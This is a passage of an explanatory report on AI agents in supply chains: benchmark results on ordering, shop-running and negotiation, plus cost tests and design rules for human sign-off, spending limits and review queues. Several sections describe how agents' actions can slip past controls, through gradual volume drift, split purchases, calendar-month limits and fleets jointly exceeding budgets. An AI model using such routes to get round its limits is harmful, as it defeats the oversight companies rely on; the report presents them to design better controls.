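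With Qwen-3 4B, the retailer's orders barely differed between runs, while the distributor's and the factory's differed most, and the differences widened as the game went on. When the researchers then held demand at 4 cases a week throughout, orders still varied widely between runs, so the agents must have caused the variation. Someone who reviewed only the retailer's orders would have seen little wrong, even though the factory's orders varied widely from one run to the next.

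A simplified mathematical model in the same paper shows how this can happen. Each firm forecasts demand by giving weight λ to the latest order it received and the rest to its previous forecast. It then orders enough to bring its stock, including deliveries on the way, up to θ times the forecast. Each agent also makes a small random error in setting that target. The variance these errors cause is multiplied at every step up the chain by at least

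Γ = 1 + 2θλ + 2θ²λ² / (2 − λ)

With θ = 3 and λ = 0.2, Γ is 2.6. If the four agents make errors of equal size, the variance of the factory's orders is at least 1 + 2.6 + 2.6² + 2.6³ ≈ 28 times the variance of the retailer's orders. The model allows negative orders and treats errors as independent, so it is more useful for explaining the mechanism than for predicting the size of the effect in a real supply chain.

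A common remedy for inconsistent answers is to ask a model the same question several times and use the most frequent reply. Long and colleagues did this with 10 and then 100 replies for every order, and the differences between runs did not shrink. Voting helps when replies vary around a sound rule, but these agents tended to overreact to backlogs and overlook beer already on its way, and most of 100 replies can contain the same mistake. A shared mistake would recur in every run, so it would not by itself make the runs differ. However, voting also leaves some variation in each order, which the supply chain amplifies.

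The spending cap worked better. It limited each agent's total spending to twice the total customer demand, which stopped agents that had run out of stock from placing huge orders. For Qwen-3 4B, it lowered the average cost of the 25-week game by 22% and the worst cost by 45%. In the 20-week game, it lowered costs by 25% for GPT-5 mini and 41% for Llama 4 Maverick. However, the researchers knew the total demand when they set the cap. A company has to estimate it, and a cap that is too low could block orders needed to meet a real surge in demand.

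Further training brought the largest improvement. The researchers had the Qwen model play many games with randomly generated demand and reinforced decisions that led to lower costs than the corresponding decisions in parallel games. When they tested it on the standard demand pattern, which differs from the demand in the training games, no firm ordered 100 or more cases in any week.

But this worked only when all four firms' experience went into one shared model. When the researchers trained a separate model for each firm on that firm's own costs, the chain performed worse than with no training at all. Wexmoor and its foundry are independent companies and would be unlikely to pool their cost data to train a joint agent, but a spending cap doesn't require them to.

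### Autonomy and position in the chain

Trumpler and colleagues, who distinguish an agent's authority from its autonomy, also proposed a way to measure autonomy and tested it in the Beer Game. Their score counts tasks. The initiative rate (IR) is the share of tasks that the agent created itself, and the consultation rate (CR) is the share for which it consulted someone else. The autonomy score is

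AS = w₁ × IR + w₂ × (1 − CR)

where the two weights add up to 1. If Wexmoor's ordering agent works on 20 tasks in a morning, of which it created 12 itself and asked a planner about 5, then IR is 0.6 and CR is 0.25. With equal weights the score is 0.675. The score describes how independently the agent worked and does not depend on whether its orders were any good.

The researchers ran 240 ten-week games. In each game, they instructed one firm's agent to act at one of five levels of autonomy, from leaving all decisions to the user to acting while the user only observed, and kept the other three agents at the middle level. They then fitted a straight line relating the firm's autonomy score to its cost.

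| Firm | Average cost | Change in cost per 0.1 of autonomy | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory | €308 | −€20 | 0.167 |
| Distributor | €211 | −€21 | 0.028 |
| Wholesaler | €190 | +€6 | 0.573 |
| Retailer | €157 | +€7 | 0.018 |

More autonomy went with lower costs at the distributor and higher costs at the retailer. The results for the factory and the wholesaler could easily be due to chance, but in a combined analysis of all four firms, the effect of autonomy became less favourable closer to the customer (p = 0.015). Trumpler and colleagues suggest that upstream firms benefit more from planning on their own initiative because the signals they receive are late and distorted, whereas a retailer sees demand directly and may overreact to it. They did not test this explanation.

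The paper concludes that firms close to the customer may need stricter human oversight, but its experiment cannot support that advice. The "user" the agents consulted was a small function that approved every request and gave no new information, so human judgement cannot explain why less autonomous retailers had lower costs. The different instructions may have changed how the agents planned.

The game was also unusually hard for the retailer. The retailer started with 16 cases, and customers wanted 24 in the first three weeks, but no order could arrive before week five. It filled only 29% of demand on average. The game is a narrow basis for deciding how much freedom to give an agent at a real company.

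### Agents that run shops

Running a shop combines ordering with setting prices and choosing products. In Project Vend, Anthropic had its model Claude run a retail shop on its own, according to *Market-Bench* (2026). In *Vending-Bench* (2025), an agent operates a single simulated vending machine. It emails people, looks up products with a search engine, tracks its cash and tells a second agent to fill the machine. A later version by Andon Labs extends the simulation to a full year.

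*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a larger task and newer models than the Beer Game studies. Each agent ran 20 vending machines for 180 simulated days. It started with 40,000 yuan, chose from 1,372 products and supplied all the machines from one warehouse. New stock took three days to reach the warehouse, and every visit to a machine cost 35 yuan. The demand model is based on a real vending company's sales records, but the way customers react to price is assumed.

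One test compared five models with a conventional program that sets stock targets from the last 30 days of sales and restocks every week. The program finished with about 211,000 yuan in cash and stock. GPT-6.1 Sol beat it in all three runs and averaged 309,000. The other four models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5, averaged between 92,000 and 148,000, and none of their 12 runs matched the program. Every run finished with more than the starting money, so a company that checked only whether its agent made a profit would not have noticed that four of the five models did worse than the conventional program.

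The agents' mistakes were often small and repetitive. In one run, Kimi K3 placed the same order for 21 products six times in about a month. The order included 80 more units of a product that had sold none in that period, although the warehouse already held 2,158. GLM-5.3-Flash made four mistakes by trying to move more stock than the warehouse held, corrected them, and repeated all four five days later. Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted almost nothing but left machines empty on a quarter of all machine-days. The agents also did not clearly improve with experience. In 13 of the 15 runs, their assets grew more slowly near the end than near the start, although changes in weather, holidays and stock may explain part of that.

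Each model had only three runs in one simulated market, so the ranking could change elsewhere. GPT-6.1 Sol's result shows that a newer model can do much better than simple rules, but the other four newer models did not. GPT-6.1 Sol's final assets varied by about 11% between runs.

### Choosing suppliers and planning capacity

*SupChain-Bench* (2026) notes that existing tests mostly cover isolated parts of a supply chain or narrow operational roles. *AIM-Bench* (2025), for instance, tests whether agents that replenish stock share four common human biases. Researchers have studied supplier selection and decisions about how much capacity to build less, and some of the relevant evidence comes from related fields.

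In one such experiment, reported in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (2025), agents chose between pairs of products in an online shop. For 14 of 17 models, a higher customer rating raised the chance of selection by 30 to 80 percentage points, and Llama 4 Maverick favoured the cheaper product by 93 points. People who faced the same pairs reacted far less strongly, and customer ratings are often a poor guide to quality. If an agent treated supplier scores the same way, it might choose Wexmoor's next motor maker on one number and neglect delivery times or the risk of depending on a single country. This may not happen, since a supplier's file contains much more than a product page, but a company can test for it by changing one score and seeing whether the agent's choice changes.

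Negotiation tests come closer to purchasing. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) measured how agents divide the gains from a deal, which are the difference between the most a buyer would pay and the least a seller would accept. The buyer's share was 38% with OpenAI's flagship model, 54% with Google's and 91% with Alibaba's. In an invented example, if Wexmoor would pay up to €100 for a motor and the maker would accept €80, the prices would be about €92, €89 and €82. An agent could therefore keep every order within its limits and still regularly pay more than another model would have paid.

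Yang and colleagues tested capacity planning in a simulated consulting business. The agent receives a list of possible projects with their workloads, revenues and risks. It decides how many people to employ, which projects to accept and when to schedule them. The simulator then runs the whole plan, and the agent cannot revise it. With GPT-4.1, accumulated earnings ranged from 2.9 million to 8.2 million depending on how the researchers organised the agent. The task resembles a strategic decision because the agent commits itself in advance, but a firm that sells its employees' time can adjust its capacity more easily than one that has built a factory. The comparison also only ranks the agents against each other, so it does not show whether any of them planned well. Yang and colleagues warn against taking their results as evidence that agents are ready to make high-stakes decisions on their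 own.

The Beer Game provides even less evidence about such decisions, because each player chooses one order quantity a week and the costs of a bad order appear within a few rounds. The main lessons for replenishment are to test an agent repeatedly, look at its worst runs and compare it with the ordering rules the company already uses. These lessons also apply to newer models, although their scores will differ from those of GPT-5 mini or Llama 4 Maverick.

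If Wexmoor asks an agent where to build a second plant, the answer depends on land, permits, wages, tariffs and demand over perhaps 20 years, and someone first has to decide which sites to consider. The company can ask the same question 30 times to see whether the recommendation changes, check the agent's arithmetic, and vary the assumptions about demand. But it can build the plant at only one site, so it will never learn what the rejected sites would have earned.

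## Choosing which decisions need human sign-off

Only 10% of supply-chain leaders trust AI to make critical decisions without human review, according to a survey in *Supply chain AI in 2026* (2026) by RELEX Solutions, which sells planning software. The figure doesn't show which decisions count as critical, so each company has to decide that for itself. Seven criteria are relevant to the choice, and a short calculation can combine several of them.

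### Seven criteria

Most companies start with the size of the loss, usually by limiting the value of an order, but a wrong decision can cost far more or far less than the order's price. Foley describes an agent that cuts safety stock using outdated supplier data, so a production line later stops for lack of parts. At Wexmoor, a missing batch of seals worth €300 might hold up €40,000 of pumps (invented figures). The relevant loss therefore includes stopped production, write-offs and penalties for late delivery.

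The analyst firm HFS Research would let a machine act if a mistake adds $50 per kilo of air freight, but would keep a person involved where the harm is clinical, such as a hospital running out of supplies. At $50 per kilo, a mistake adds $10,000 to a 200-kilo shipment and $500,000 to a ten-tonne one. A company that adopts such a rule has to limit the total added cost as well as the cost per kilo.

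The *cost of reversal* determines whether an error leads to a bill or a lasting loss, so *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a paper on automation in software development and security, treats reversibility as the most important criterion. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) sort agents' actions into five classes, from reading data, which changes nothing, to disclosing it, which nobody can take back. They hold that a user can restore an earlier state exactly only if a full record of it exists, the user can restore it without help, and no outsider has seen or acted on the change. A purchase order fails the last condition once the supplier reads it. Wexmoor can then only compensate, for instance by paying a cancellation fee, so it needs to know the fee and the cancellation deadline.

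People can easily disagree about what is reversible. Sufi rated 148 software tools, mostly by approving ratings that an AI had proposed. His ratings matched the pair's draft register for only 75, and he judged 67 of the others harder to undo than the register did. The ratings differed partly in what they assumed about who might see a change and who could repair it. Undoing an action can also do damage. In the pair's tests, restoring an earlier version of a file sometimes erased work added since. Cancelling an order for motors could likewise disrupt a production schedule that a colleague has built around it.

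*Novelty* matters because an agent's record is least informative about decisions unlike any it has made before. The agent may not recognise that a case is new, so the rules should list signs that a simple program can check, such as a supplier with no earlier orders or a price outside the range of the past two years. A new counterparty may also be fraudulent, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* asks whether an adversary could shape the information behind each action. A person should review an email that announces a supplier's new bank account, even if the next payment is small.

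The *review window* determines whether sign-off is possible. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* divides the window by the time a competent person needs for the review. If the result is below 1, nobody can approve each action, and the company must either automate without individual approval or not automate. Even when approval is possible, it may not be worth the delay. HFS Research argues that waiting seven hours for someone to log in and approve a new route can cost more than taking a wrong route. A long window removes that objection but does not make the review worthwhile. For example, Wexmoor could wait two weeks to order some of its bolts, but it still has no reason to ask a planner to approve the order.

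*Effects on other firms and workers* need separate attention because a company's accounts omit most of them. In TechTarget's *GenAI is ready for more autonomy but supply chains are not*, SAP's David Vallejo said that businesses still want a person involved when a decision concerns several companies and affects commitments to customers. Zhang (2026), in *Redesigning Supply Chains for Autonomous AI Agents*, imagines an agent that buys during a price spike, slightly above past levels but within its programmed tolerance. The invoices differ from the expected cost by 12%, the buyer disputes that its agent had authority to pay so much, and a small supplier may have to wait for its money during the dispute.

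A worker affected by a decision may also have something relevant to say about it. Palmer (2026), in *The red flag for AI?*, opposes human review of every AI decision in advance but makes an exception for decisions that seriously affect an individual. For those decisions, he wants someone who can hear the person and change the outcome. At Wexmoor, this exception would cover an agent's proposal to stop giving work to a particular driver.

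If the law reserves a decision for a board or a contracting officer, the company needs that approval even if the review seems to add little.

The last criterion is *information the agent lacks*. A director at Wiliot, which sells technology for tracking goods, gives several examples in TechRadar's *AI agents shouldn’t run your supply chain*. A jump in stock may be preparation for a promotion that most of the company has not heard about, and a buyer may tolerate a supplier's delay because of a sensitive negotiation. If the agent wrongly proposes cutting the promotion stock, a planner who hasn't heard of the promotion either would approve the cut. Sign-off helps here only if the proposal goes to someone who has the missing information or can get it.

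*From human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop* (Supply Chain Management Review, 2026) includes a case study of a consumer-goods manufacturer whose agents detected that demand in one region was running more than 5% above plan. They projected that the region's distribution centre would run out of stock within 14 days and recommended moving 1,000 units from an overstocked centre. They based this partly on an apparent shortage at a competitor and a regional promotion that nobody had planned for. The planners, who kept the final decision, had time to ask the sales team about both.

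### The sign-off test

Suppose p is the chance that an agent's proposal is seriously wrong, and L is what the company loses if such a proposal takes effect. Without sign-off, the expected loss is p·L.

With sign-off, the reviewer stops a share d of the seriously wrong proposals. This share is the *detection rate*. The expected loss falls to p·(1 − d)·L, so the review saves p·d·L on average. In return, the company pays c for the reviewer's work and k for the delay. It also loses something whenever the reviewer rejects a good proposal. If f is the chance of rejecting a good proposal and G is the value then lost, that adds (1 − p)·f·G. Sign-off therefore pays when

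p·d·L > c + k + (1 − p)·f·G

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a similar test for software that reads financial documents. Review has the lower expected cost if q < 1 − r − c/L, where q is the chance that the software is right and r is the chance of an error remaining after review. Substituting q = 1 − p and r = p·(1 − d) gives p·d·L > c, the same test without the terms for delay and wrongly rejected proposals. The paper concludes that no single confidence threshold suits every case. A 5% chance of error may be acceptable in an order for bolts but far too high in a ten-year lease.

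L includes more than the price of the order, and c includes more than the reviewer's wages. *Queue & AI* (2026) counts the delay to other work waiting for the same person as part of the cost of review, so the chance of error must be higher to justify a busy planner's review. The test compares sign-off with letting the proposal through. If a spending limit or an *automated reviewer* (a program or model that checks an agent's proposed actions and can block them) already stops some errors, p should count only those that remain.

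### Three invented cases

The figures for the three decisions below are invented. In the last two, the reviewer rejects 5% of good proposals, and each of these rejections loses €50,000 for the contract or €4 million for the distribution centre.

| | Stock order | Supplier contract | Distribution centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of serious error (p) | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Detection rate (d) | 15% | 40% | 50% |
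| Loss from a serious error (L) | €1,000 | €500,000 | €15 million |
| **Expected loss avoided** | **€1.50** | **€10,000** | **€750,000** |
| Review (c) | €5 | €1,200 | €50,000 |
| Delay (k) | Ignored | €1,000 | €200,000 |
| Good proposals rejected | Ignored | €2,375 | €180,000 |
| **Total cost of sign-off** | **€5** | **€4,575** | **€430,000** |
| Break-even detection rate | 50% | 18% | 29% |

Reviewing the stock order costs €5, for six minutes of a planner's time at €50 an hour. Wexmoor would spend €1,500 a day reviewing 300 such orders and avoid €450 of expected losses. Review would break even only if planners caught half of the serious errors, or if the agent made serious errors in more than 3.3% of orders. The company might therefore require sign-off for a few weeks after replacing the agent's model, while the new error rate is unknown.

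The supplier contract passes the test comfortably and would still barely pass if the detection rate were half as high. The distribution centre would fail at half its detection rate, because at 25% sign-off would avoid €375,000 of expected losses and cost €430,000. A board that approves sites after a short presentation could therefore cost the company more than it saves. The better response is to improve the review. If an independent site study for another €100,000 raised detection from 25% to 50%, it would avoid a further €375,000.

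Results like these depend heavily on the detection rate, and a company has to measure its own. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026) proves that sending cases to a reviewer improves overall accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the system on those cases. Under the cost test, weaker reviewers make each review less worthwhile, but a company that aims for a fixed level of reliability, whatever it costs, would need more reviews to reach its target. In the calculations of *READY or Not* (2026), lowering the assumed success rate of human review from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to people by 23 percentage points, to 76%.

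The test treats all proposals in a class alike, so it leads to reviewing all of them or none. Reviewing some of them can make sense if errors spread from one unreviewed action to the next. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) offers a simple model in which an agent takes a share a of its actions without review, and each of those causes an expected harm of h·(1 + βa). The factor β measures how strongly errors spread. With a review cost of c, the average cost per action is

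T(a) = c·(1 − a) + h·a·(1 + βa)

If c is larger than h, this is lowest at a = (c − h) / (2βh), capped at 1. In the paper's examples, the best share of unreviewed actions is 78% when h is about a third of the review cost, 8% when h is 80% of it, and zero when h exceeds it. These numbers are only illustrative, and the model assumes that a reviewer catches every error.

### Where the test fails

For rare decisions, nobody knows p. Wexmoor can estimate it for replenishment orders from thousands of cases, but may open one distribution centre in ten years. It can then ask how high p would have to be for sign-off to pay. Solving the test for p gives

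p > (c + k + f·G) / (d·L + f·G)

The result for the distribution centre is 5.8%. Directors who cannot say whether the chance of a serious error is 10% or 30% may still agree that it is above 6%.

The test also covers only one proposal at a time, while errors often occur together. IMDA gives the example of an agent that makes up a stock figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little. In the earlier example of Wexmoor's faulty forecast, no single order would have justified sign-off, but together the orders left the company with unneeded parts worth millions of euros.

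Averages are a poor guide when a loss could ruin the company. Suppose a contract has a 0.1% chance of costing Wexmoor €30 million, which would bankrupt it (invented figures). A review that costs €20,000 and catches half of such errors avoids an average loss of only €15,000, so it fails the test. A group with thousands of similar contracts could accept that result, but Wexmoor would not survive to make up the loss on later contracts. It should require sign-off for anything that could threaten its survival. Because the reviewer would still miss half the errors, Wexmoor should also cap what any one contract can cost.

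If L includes only the company's own losses, the calculation leaves out harm to outsiders. Suppose that wrongly dropping the foundry would cost Wexmoor €3,000 and the foundry €200,000 (also invented). With p at 5% and d at 40%, sign-off avoids €60 of expected loss for Wexmoor and €4,060 for the two firms together. A €500 review therefore fails the test if L includes only Wexmoor's losses, but easily passes if it includes both firms'. A company can count other people's losses in L, but it has little financial reason to, and some harms, such as the loss of someone's livelihood, have no agreed price. A fixed sign-off requirement is safer for decisions that could cause such harms.

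### The value of waiting

A reviewer can also answer a proposal with "not yet", which the test leaves out. *Metis AI* (2026) similarly argues that expected-value calculations treat an irreversible step as a one-off when it is part of an evolving commitment. The economists Dixit and Pindyck (1994) make this argument more precisely in *Investment under Uncertainty*, where they explain investment by the fact that firms cannot undo most of it and remain uncertain about what it will earn.

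Suppose that Wexmoor can build a second plant for €40 million. Parliament will soon vote on a subsidy for farm irrigation. The plant will be worth €60 million if the subsidy passes and €25 million if it fails, and both outcomes are equally likely (invented figures, ignoring discounting and any profit lost by starting later). If Wexmoor builds now, its average gain is

0.5 × €60 million + 0.5 × €25 million − €40 million = €2.5 million

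If Wexmoor waits for the vote, it will build only if the subsidy passes, so its average gain is 0.5 × (€60 million − €40 million) = €10 million. Being able to wait is worth €7.5 million, so Wexmoor should be willing to pay up to that much for the right to buy the same site on the same terms after the vote. An agent that only checks whether a plant's expected value exceeds its cost would propose building at once, and a director who only checked the agent's arithmetic would approve, because the arithmetic would be correct.

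Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives an example that includes discounting and lost income. A factory costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 now, and from next year it will sell for either $150 or $50, with equal chance. At an interest rate of 10%, the investment is worth $300 if the firm builds now and $386 if it waits a year to see the new price. If the factory cost less than $642, the firm should build at once, because the first year's lost income would outweigh the benefit of knowing the price.

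The standard rule applies again if the firm cannot wait. Pindyck gives the example of a competitor about to enter a market with room for only one firm. For Wexmoor, a rival that used the delay to take €15 million of the plant's value in the good case would cancel the whole advantage of waiting, since 0.5 × (€60 million − €15 million − €40 million) is again €2.5 million.

The delay cost k in the sign-off test can therefore be negative for a large investment, but only if useful information arrives during the delay. A proposal that sits in a director's inbox for two weeks usually gains nothing from the wait. Whoever prepares a proposal for a new plant should state what the company could learn by waiting, when it would learn it, and what the wait would cost.

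### Network, capacity and procurement

The criteria might divide Wexmoor's decisions as follows. The last column lists totals that someone should track, because acts that individually fit a general authorisation can add up.

| Area | Needs sign-off | Fits a general authorisation | Total to track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network changes | Opening or closing a warehouse; permanently changing which warehouse serves a region | Moving stock between existing warehouses; serving a region from another warehouse for up to two weeks | Share of each region's orders that come from another warehouse |
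| Capacity investment | Building a plant; buying a production line; leasing storage for more than a year | Renting storage by the week; replacing worn parts on existing machines | Yearly spending on temporary capacity |
| Procurement | New suppliers; multi-year or exclusive contracts; dropping a supplier; changes to bank details | Repeat orders within the operating limits; substitutes with the same specification and warranty | Each supplier's share of volume; undelivered orders |

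In capacity investment, a general authorisation suits only small or short-lived commitments, because larger decisions are rare and hard to undo. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) makes a similar distinction in procurement, where a multi-year exclusive contract above the agent's threshold goes to the procurement director, while routine reorders go ahead. The director sees the proposed terms, the evidence about the supplier and the market, and the rule that triggered the review.

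The warranty condition for substitutes comes from a scenario of Zhang's. A manufacturer's main supplier runs short of electronic components, and the purchasing system moves volume to a second supplier within its tolerances. The parts arrive on time but have different warranty terms, and weeks later defects rise. The general authorisation had covered delivery but not the warranty. To prevent this, someone had to think of the warranty when writing the conditions, but no planner needed to see every substitution.

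The combined size of repeated decisions matters when choosing which ones need sign-off. For example, each weekly storage rental is small and easy to end, but 52 renewals in a row amount to a year's lease that nobody approved.

### Drift and split purchases

Suppose one of Wexmoor's two motor makers supplies 40% of its motors and is slightly cheaper than the other. Each week, the ordering agent moves another 0.5 percentage points of volume to the cheaper maker. After 52 weeks, that maker supplies 40 + 52 × 0.5 = 66%. No order is unusually large, and each follows the rules. But Wexmoor now depends mainly on one maker, and the other may have promised its spare capacity to someone else. If the agent had proposed the whole shift at once, the proposal would have gone to the managing director.

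A limit on the weekly change would have stopped this gradual shift only if it was below 0.5 points. A limit of 8 points a quarter would not have stopped it, because the share moves only 6.5 points in 13 weeks and the count then starts again. The trigger has to measure the distance from the share that a person last approved. With a limit of 5 points from that share, the agent would have to ask for approval after ten weeks.

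Buyers can get past a limit on single orders by splitting a purchase into smaller ones. *Provable Compliance* (2026), which describes a system for checking payments, gives the example of an agent that may spend up to $5,000 per transaction and $25,000 a month on approved cloud services. The monthly limit holds even if the agent splits its payments. But if the limit applies to calendar months, the agent could spend $25,000 on 31 March and another $25,000 the next day. Applying the limit to a rolling 30-day period prevents this.

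*Provable Authority* (2026) continues the example with a proposal to buy from a new vendor for $50,000. The manager who delegated the authority must approve the exact terms, and because the amount exceeds $25,000, a second person must approve them too. Their approval covers only this purchase, so the agent's next proposal faces the same limits as before. Without this rule, one exception could gradually become standard practice.

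A limit must also be up to date when the agent commits the company to a deal. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a buyer who authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises partway through the negotiations that it should have been $10,000, and corrects the figure. Because the agent checked its authority only at the start, it closes a deal above the new limit. The paper recommends that the agent ask for confirmation before the final commitment, and suggests that marketplaces offer a cooling-off period.

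Several agents can together exceed a company's overall limit even if each stays within its own. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler (2026), in *The Irreversibility Budget*, simulated 50 purchasing agents that could each place orders of up to $50,000. The company was willing to risk $250,000 in total, counting only the part of each purchase it could not recover. When a price alert prompted the agents to buy at the same time, every purchase passed the individual checks, but together the agents exceeded the company's limit in all 300 runs, by a factor of 2.4 on average. With 1,000 agents, the factor was 48.

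Mohammadi and Bindschaedler then added a shared running total. Before each purchase, a program outside the agents' control added 52% of its value to the total, a cautious estimate of how much could not be recovered. The program refused the purchase if the total would exceed $250,000. The fleet stayed within this limit in every run. When agents split a $1.5 million transfer into small pieces, the individual checks let all of it through, but the running total let through only $459,000. Stopping the fleet after losses had appeared worked less well, because the purchases that caused them had already gone through.

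The running total also blocked useful purchases. Only 14% of those prompted by the price alert went through, and later ones had to wait until the budget was renewed. When a person could approve up to 50 extra purchases per period, 93% of the later purchases went ahead, but exposure rose by $75,000. The total protected the company less well when the price shock made purchases harder to recover. When the recoverable share fell from 75% to 25%, the fleet exceeded the limit in 59% of runs while the total still showed it as safe. These results come from a simulation with assumed prices and recovery rates, so a company would have to set its own values and err on the high side when estimating losses.

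When a running total reaches its limit, the system can ask for approval instead of refusing the action. *The Controllability Trap* (2026) describes this approach for military agents. A program scores each action by how irreversible it is and adds up the scores. When the sum reaches a limit set by the commander, the agent must pause and ask for new authorisation. Wexmoor could set a similar limit on each motor maker's share of its orders. The purchasing manager would then approve the overall shift once, rather than every order that led to it.

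### Lists, expected losses and track records

The simplest way for companies to turn the criteria into rules is a fixed list of categories that always need sign-off. Anyone can apply it, an auditor can check it, and it requires no estimate of p. But lists are crude and tend to grow. Palmer argues that requirements for human review formally apply to a narrow class of significant decisions, but in practice spread well beyond it into procurement standards and company policies. He compares the result to an 1865 British law that required a man with a red flag to walk 60 yards ahead of every self-propelled vehicle. He prefers testing, live monitoring and automatic stops, though he offers no measurements of how well they work.

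*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) requires an agent to ask a person if its chance of success is below a set level, if the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or if the cost exceeds its spending limit. The guide gives purchases as an example of irreversible actions, so following it would send every Wexmoor order to a planner, as would a literal reading of IMDA's advice. Categories on a list must therefore be narrow, such as "orders for custom castings" instead of "purchases".

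Under an expected-loss threshold, a company sends a proposal to a person only if its expected loss exceeds a set amount. This directs reviewers to the cases where they can prevent the most loss. But if the estimated probability of error comes from the agent's own confidence, an overconfident agent's proposals can skip review when they most need it. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* adds that accurate confidence in each piece of a document does not guarantee accurate confidence in the whole. For example, an agent may be right to trust its reading of every line in a price list and still order the wrong quantity.

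A company can avoid much of this problem by applying the test to classes of decisions, using error rates from its own records. For the stock order in the table, p is 1%, d is 15%, review costs €5, and a serious error costs half the order's value. Review then pays only if the possible loss exceeds €3,333, which means an order of more than about €6,700. Wexmoor's actual limit of €5,000 is somewhat stricter. If its planners caught 30% of serious errors instead of 15%, the threshold would fall to about €3,300, because better reviewers make smaller orders worth reviewing.

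A third approach is to widen an agent's authority as its record grows, as companies do with new employees. This works best for frequent decisions. If an agent makes 300 independent decisions without a serious error, the company can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. Wexmoor's ordering agent places 300 orders in a day, but those orders are not independent because they share one forecast, and some mistakes take months to show. An agent that proposed one supplier contract a month would need 25 years to reach 300. A good record with €2,000 orders is also weak evidence about €50,000 ones, and replacing the underlying model can make the old record irrelevant.

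An agent's authority should also be easy to narrow. *Agent-Native Applications* describes a purchasing agent that, during a quarter, repeatedly comes close to revealing confidential information or accepts unusually narrow margins when negotiating with new suppliers. No single deal breaks a rule, but the pattern justifies lowering the agent's threshold or requiring human review of all new suppliers.

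For Wexmoor, it makes sense to keep a short, fixed list of decisions that always need human sign-off because they involve a legal duty, could ruin the company or would seriously affect an individual worker. These decisions should stay on the list however well the agent performs. For other decisions, Wexmoor can set approval limits based on expected losses and adjust them based on the agent's record. Raising the ordering agent's limit from €5,000 to €6,500 after a quarter without serious errors might be reasonable, but the purchasing manager should sign off the change because it authorises all later orders between those amounts.

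## How many decisions a person can review

Reviewers divide their time among many proposals, which the sign-off test doesn't account for. A company also has to know how many proposals its reviewers can get through before the review windows close.

### Hours of work

Brantholt, an invented retailer with invented figures, has an agent that drafts 10,000 orders a day. At three minutes each, reviewing them all would take 500 hours, which is a day's work for about 63 people if they review for eight hours without a pause. If Brantholt referred only 2% of the orders to a person, the reviews would take 10 hours, which two people could share. Wexmoor could just about review all 300 of its daily orders, which at six minutes each would take 30 of the 48 hours its six planners work in a day.

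Referring 2% of orders protects Brantholt only if they are the right 2%. Suppose 1% of the agent's orders, or 100 a day, are seriously wrong. A random 2% would contain about two of them, and even a perfect reviewer would miss the other 98. Good selection can catch more than reviewing everything. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to running agents that write software, cites an experiment in which targeted referral raised detection by about 15% over blanket oversight, at the same 1% false-alarm rate. It attributes the difference to blanket oversight spreading a fixed review capacity over more cases, which leaves less scrutiny for each. Wrong orders may be harder to select than suspicious behaviour by a coding agent, because a wrong quantity can look ordinary.

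### Waiting for a reviewer

Having enough hours in the day does not guarantee a decision in time, because proposals arrive unevenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer, who can finish μ proposals an hour on average, and proposals that arrive at random at an average rate of λ an hour. As long as λ is smaller than μ, the mean time from proposal to decision, including the review itself, is

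1 / (μ − λ)

The share of proposals that take longer than *w* hours is e^(−(μ − λ)w). One of Brantholt's reviewers handles proposed changes of carrier, which lapse after 30 minutes. She needs an average of three minutes for each, so μ is 20.

| Proposals an hour (λ) | Share of time she is busy | Mean time to a decision | Decisions that come too late |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 70% | 10 minutes | 5% |
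| 16 | 80% | 15 minutes | 14% |
| 18 | 90% | 30 minutes | 37% |
| 19 | 95% | 1 hour | 61% |

Going from 16 to 19 proposals an hour adds less than a fifth to her work but makes the average decision take four times as long. At 19 an hour, most of her decisions come too late to matter, but a manager who sees that she is busy 95% of the time might think the staffing is efficient.

In the model, proposals arrive independently, and the reviewer takes them in order of arrival, has no other duties and never slows down. Its queue has already settled into a steady pattern, and review times follow an exponential distribution, with many short reviews and a few long ones. Real reviewers take breaks, and their attention tends to fall over a session.

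Another assumption, that she works through expired proposals along with live ones, is easier to change. If software removed every proposal that had waited 30 minutes unread, she would no longer spend time on proposals that nobody could use. At 19 proposals an hour, only about 13% would then miss the window, including those that expired while she was reading them. But Brantholt would have to decide what happens to the proposals the software removes.

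Uneven review times make the wait longer. *Queue & AI* uses a standard formula for the average wait before a review begins:

ρ / (1 − ρ) × (1 + c²) / 2 × m

Here ρ is the share of time the reviewer is busy, m is the average review time, and c is the standard deviation of review times divided by their average. In the simple model c is 1, and at 16 proposals an hour the average wait is 12 minutes. If nine reviews in ten take one minute and the tenth takes 21, the average review still takes three minutes, but c² is 4 and the average wait rises to 30 minutes. Brantholt could therefore shorten the queue by sending the complicated cases to someone else, even if the total work stayed the same.

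Errors the reviewer misses can also create more work for her later. If 2% of the proposals each lead to an hour of phone calls, the average time she spends per proposal rises from three minutes to 4.2. She can then handle only about 14 proposals an hour, while 16 arrive.

*Queue & AI* concludes that as the queue grows, a reviewer should skip more low-risk proposals and spend less time on the rest, because each review holds up more waiting proposals. This may be reasonable for each proposal, but it lets more errors through, and repairing them lengthens the queue further. The paper derives this mathematically and does not test it on real reviewers. *Agent-Native Applications* also warns that frequent or hurried approval requests can lower the quality of review.

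### Disruptions

Suppose a storm closes a port and proposed changes of carrier triple from 16 to 48 an hour. Brantholt's reviewer still finishes 20 an hour, so the backlog grows by 28 an hour. The formula for the mean time no longer applies because it requires arrivals to stay below capacity. Even if she starts with an empty queue, ten proposals are waiting after about 21 minutes, and the next one will wait half an hour. After four hours, 112 proposals are waiting, which is 5.6 hours of work. When arrivals return to 16 an hour, she reduces the backlog by only four an hour and would need 28 hours to clear it.

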